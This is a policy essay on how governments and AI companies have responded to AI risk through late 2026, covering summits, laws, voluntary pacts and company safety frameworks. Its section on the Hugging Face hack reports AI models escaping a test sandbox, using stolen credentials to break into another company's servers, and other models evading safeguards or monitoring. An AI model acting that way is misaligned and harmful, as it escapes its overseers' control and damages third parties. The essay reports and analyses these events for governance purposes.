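In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. Advanced chips may spread to too many places, better methods may reduce the number of chips a developer needs, or someone may release a dangerous model that nobody can recall. Since nobody knows when this will happen, Barnett recommends taking cheap steps now to preserve that ability. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) calls for an international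 AI agency.

Mengesha and colleagues start from what a response would require instead of trying to predict which disaster will happen. Britain's preparation for influenza shows the danger of planning for only one scenario. Britain's national risk assessment also leaves out new risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year, which could exclude many AI disasters.

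The method pairs actions with targets to produce 65 capabilities, such as containing a model that is already in use. Raters then consider scenarios in which people lose control of AI, someone uses it to seize power, or it helps with a biological or computer attack. For each capability and scenario, they judge whether the capability would help, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rate how much it would achieve and what harm it might do to others.

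In a pilot, the team rated 13 of the capabilities. All but one generally needed to be prepared in advance. Existing institutions could partly handle biological and computer attacks, but they were much less ready for a loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If each had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that all 12 worked would be about 28% (0.9¹²).

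Mengesha and colleagues rated the capabilities themselves, with at most two ratings for each, and say they consider the results tentative. The most useful finding may be that two capabilities, mobilising institutions at home and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under almost every strategy they considered. Governments could therefore start on these before agreeing on how likely a disaster is. As cheap first steps, the team suggests naming in advance which institution would lead in each kind of crisis and checking whether it has working contacts with AI companies and with regulators in allied countries.

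## What have governments and companies done about AI so far?

Governments and companies have had to deal with AI directly since 2023, and their record is better evidence about AI than any comparison with climate change or COVID-19. The EU, China and a few US states have passed binding rules. Nearly everything the United States and China have both agreed to is voluntary. The number of promises grew quickly in the second half of 2026, after AI models broke into another company's servers during a company's test.

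### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration saying that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm. The declaration required nothing of them, but the summit led to a shared scientific review, the International AI Safety Report. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to build or release a model if they could not keep its risks within limits that each company would set for itself.

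The next two summits, the AI Action Summit in France in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in India a year later, focused less on safety and more on investment, jobs and access for poorer countries. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) describes the discussion in France as "distinctly anti-regulation" and notes that the United States and Britain did not sign even a watered-down declaration. It contrasts this with the first yearly climate conference in 1995, where governments judged their earlier efforts inadequate even though a strong scientific consensus was still years away.

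The theme changed partly because more countries were invited. Most of them don't build frontier AI and worry more about being left out than about losing control of it.

### The United Nations and the two leading powers

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to review the evidence on AI each year, and a Global Dialogue where governments discuss how to govern AI. The panel is the closest thing so far to the "IPCC for AI" that Chatonsky and others want. But its mandate excludes military uses, the United States voted against appointing its members, and neither the panel nor the Dialogue can make binding rules.

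The United States and China have made few bilateral agreements on AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can check that the other is complying, though neither has much reason to let AI make that decision.

Talks on military AI have been even slower. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without further human input. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to draft a text and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

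*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13 documents from international bodies, of which only the EU's AI Act is a binding regulation. The others include a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics that 193 countries have endorsed. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU and 18 countries had signed it by March 2026, but nobody had ratified it, so it did not yet bind anyone.

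### New coalitions in late 2026

Smaller groups of governments became more active in the autumn of 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the President of Finland, lists leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission, but no American or Chinese leader. Those listed want companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model, and UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

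Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for a UN convention on AI the same month and cited the agreements on climate change and the law of the sea as examples (IANS, *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks*, 2026). The climate convention is a modest model, since it set no binding limits on emissions. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Balakrishnan thinks it is too late to ask for a safety pause while the United States and China are speeding up. In October, Singapore's prime minister also proposed a trial of international reporting on serious AI incidents (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026).

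On 9 November France gathered six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, to sign the Paris Call. Under the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), the signers will develop a common way to evaluate frontier models and publish the results that are not sensitive. They also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, a commitment that means little in a country whose authorities have set none. Google, Meta and xAI were not among the first signers. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the call is too weak.

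### Laws that companies have to obey

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and regulates "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have also had to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The EU can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue if they don't. The law also applies to foreign companies that serve Europeans, including American and Chinese developers.

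The EU has had trouble keeping to its timetable for regulating AI. High-risk systems were due to comply with its rules in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of those rules, in some cases until August 2028. It said the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The European Parliament and the member governments both backed a delay in March 2026.

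The United States has no comparable federal law, and the most important state law on frontier AI is California's. Since January 2026, that law has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. Developers must also report critical incidents to the state, but a loss of control generally counts only if it kills or injures someone or if the model deceives its developer in a dangerous way. New York passed a similar law in December 2025. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) describes a White House proposal that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. It was still a proposal in July.

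China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. Companies must pass a security assessment and register a chatbot before offering it to the public, and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content. Regulators can keep a chatbot off the market, a power no American agency has. But the rules deal mainly with the content chatbots produce for the public, and they exempt systems that companies use only for their own research.

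### The White House Accord

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the US government 30 days of access to advanced models before release. The period was 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). In September, advocacy groups were still asking the White House to publish its framework for reviewing the models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

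On 29 September Trump and the leading American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding", with four layers of controls that include outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. The companies also promised to work to keep their AI from hacking into other systems. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the pact only "a start".

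The accord now has deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story from December 2026, reports that each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by the same day. These dates make it easier to see which companies have broken their promises. But the companies choose and pay their own auditors, and nobody can fine them for missing a deadline.

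### Company safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. In its framework, a company lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and explains how it will test for them and what safeguards it will add if a model has them. A company can rewrite its framework at any time. Anthropic, for example, has made any slowdown conditional on what its rivals do.

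Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that the frameworks concentrate on preventing a disaster and include little on how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. For example, if a model copied itself out of a company's control but could not make itself smarter, other developers, cloud providers and governments would all need to act, and they might be discussing how to do so for the first time. Mengesha blames this weakness on free riding, and adds that companies prefer to keep their plans vague because publishing a trigger for action limits their freedom to compete.

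The paper proposes a public registry where companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file dated plans stating what they would do in a set of scenarios, and when. They could also post a bond, which they would lose if a scenario occurred and they failed to act.

Mengesha suggests that openness may substantially improve coordination even without legal commitments, citing experiments with climate thresholds. Barrett and Dannenberg's results give some reason to doubt this, since most of their players broke their pledges when the threshold was very uncertain. Nobody knows where the dangerous thresholds for AI lie, so the bond may matter more than the registry.

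### The Hugging Face hack

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills, with some safeguards switched off, in a supposedly "highly isolated" environment. The models got onto the internet and used stolen credentials to look for information that would help them with the test. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that hundreds of AI agents coordinated the work on a message board.

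Nate Soares called the hack a warning shot. Others were less impressed, including the computer scientist John Thickstun, who pointed out that OpenAI needed to raise money and that investors take stories about dangerous models as a sign that the models are powerful. This is a fair reason to be wary of OpenAI's account, but the company also had a lot to lose by admitting that its models had broken into another business.

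More disclosures followed. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, such as models trying to get around safeguards or avoid monitoring. Some of the incidents came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most are not known to have harmed anyone. OpenAI still paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Executives at several AI companies called for slower development and stronger rules.

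The White House Accord came about ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Its clause on hacking suggests the incident influenced the accord, which Basu describes as Washington's response to a run of safety failures. By comparison, Congress took 17 months to pass a law after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, though that law was binding.

The responses also only partly address the incident. Mills reports that the test involved an unreleased model, so the 30-day review before release would probably have come too late to prevent the hack. OpenAI alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume training. It also kept launching products, including several unveiled on the day of the accord that were designed to make AI more capable and independent.

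### Fake images and a bombed school

Governments acted faster when the harm was easier to see. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real women and children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within about two weeks, and Britain's regulator opened an investigation. Grok's developer, xAI, then restricted the feature, and the two countries later lifted their blocks. The victims were identifiable, nobody doubted that Grok had made the pictures, and few people were willing to defend such images. Regulators could also use existing laws.

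The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, did far more harm but has had less effect on AI policy. It killed about 120 children during the American and Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026. The US military was using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system. Newsweek reported in November that press accounts citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, and Amodei said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

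By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings, so people could still interpret Minab either as a warning about military AI or as an ordinary intelligence failure, depending on whether they wanted limits on the technology. Both interpretations may be partly right, since software that speeds up targeting leaves people less time to notice that a map is out of date. The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons came nine months after the war began, but those talks had started long before the war. Any new rules might not cover a system that recommends targets for people to approve.

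### Is AI diplomacy faster than climate diplomacy?

The table measures time from the first prominent warning by a group of experts. For climate change, this is a 1979 report from the US National Academy of Sciences. For AI, it is the statement on extinction risk that leading scientists and executives signed in May 2023.

| Step | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expert warning | 1979 | 2023 |
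| First shared international assessment | 1990 (11 years) | January 2025 (under 2 years) |
| First treaty open for signature | 1992 (13 years) | September 2024 (16 months), not in force by March 2026 |
| First treaty with binding limits on the main countries' conduct | 1997 (18 years) | None after three and a half years |

By this count, AI diplomacy has been several times faster than climate diplomacy, but the result depends on when the count starts. In 2015, thousands of researchers signed an open letter on making AI safe and beneficial. Counting from that letter, the first assessment took ten years and the first treaty took nine, not much less than for climate change. The AI treaty also has far fewer signatories. Only 18 countries and the EU have signed it, while more than 150 countries signed the climate convention within about a year.

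AI has also changed far more in the time available to respond. Between 1979 and 1997, the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air rose by about 8%. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR reports, the length of the tasks AI can complete grows by 8% in about 12 days. At that rate, it would have grown by more than half between the disclosure of the Hugging Face hack and the White House Accord, and will have nearly tripled by the deadline for hiring auditors. A doubling in task length does not mean a doubling in danger, so these figures don't measure exactly how far behind governments are, but they do show that an AI rule can go out of date much sooner than a climate rule.

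The technology changed while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and lawmakers had to add rules for these models while they were negotiating the rest of the Act.

Perlo considers the argument that climate diplomacy was slow because warming was slow. If so, governments might act faster against a faster danger, and the events of late 2026 give this some support. Perlo is not reassured, because climate diplomacy was too slow even for climate change. Perlo also draws a lesson from the Kyoto Protocol. Its negotiators paid too little attention to whether the US Senate would ratify it, and an AI treaty would also need the Senate's approval.

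### What do voters want?

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development (The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026)). The worry was growing before the hack. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37% in 2021.

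Fewer people treat AI as a priority. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, very few named AI, and far more named the economy, immigration or the government. AI has probably moved up since then. But much of the opposition that politicians hear is about data centres, which residents blame for higher electricity bills. Politicians could respond by moving a data centre or subsidising bills, without making AI any safer.

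AI companies have a lot at stake and spend accordingly. The Straits Times reports that people who run or invest in them made some of the largest personal donations in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a Trump-aligned committee. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million, 25 times the maximum fine for a violation of California's AI law. This looks like the distributive conflict that slowed climate policy.

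### How optimists and pessimists read this record

Optimists can point out that people reacted before AI had caused a catastrophe, as Schubert and Barnett expected. The Trump administration revoked Biden's order on AI safety in January 2025, but 20 months later it was asking companies to hire safety auditors. OpenAI paused some of its training. Since the start of 2023, Europe and California have adopted laws that require frontier developers to manage serious risks.

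Pessimists can reply that the companies have mostly written their own rules. Basu sums up the accord's terms as "police yourselves". The strictest law, the AI Act, is behind schedule. The coalitions that want mandatory testing do not include the United States or China, where nearly all frontier AI is built. The summits also moved away from safety while AI was improving quickly, and regained momentum only after something went wrong.

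The optimists are right that societies have reacted to AI, and a forecast that assumed they wouldn't is already wrong. But the pessimists have the better case on whether the reaction is strong enough, because no government has yet forced a leading developer to stop or delay a frontier model that it wanted to build. The accord's deadlines of 31 December and 31 January will soon provide a small test, because if a company misses them, the White House will have to decide whether to respond.
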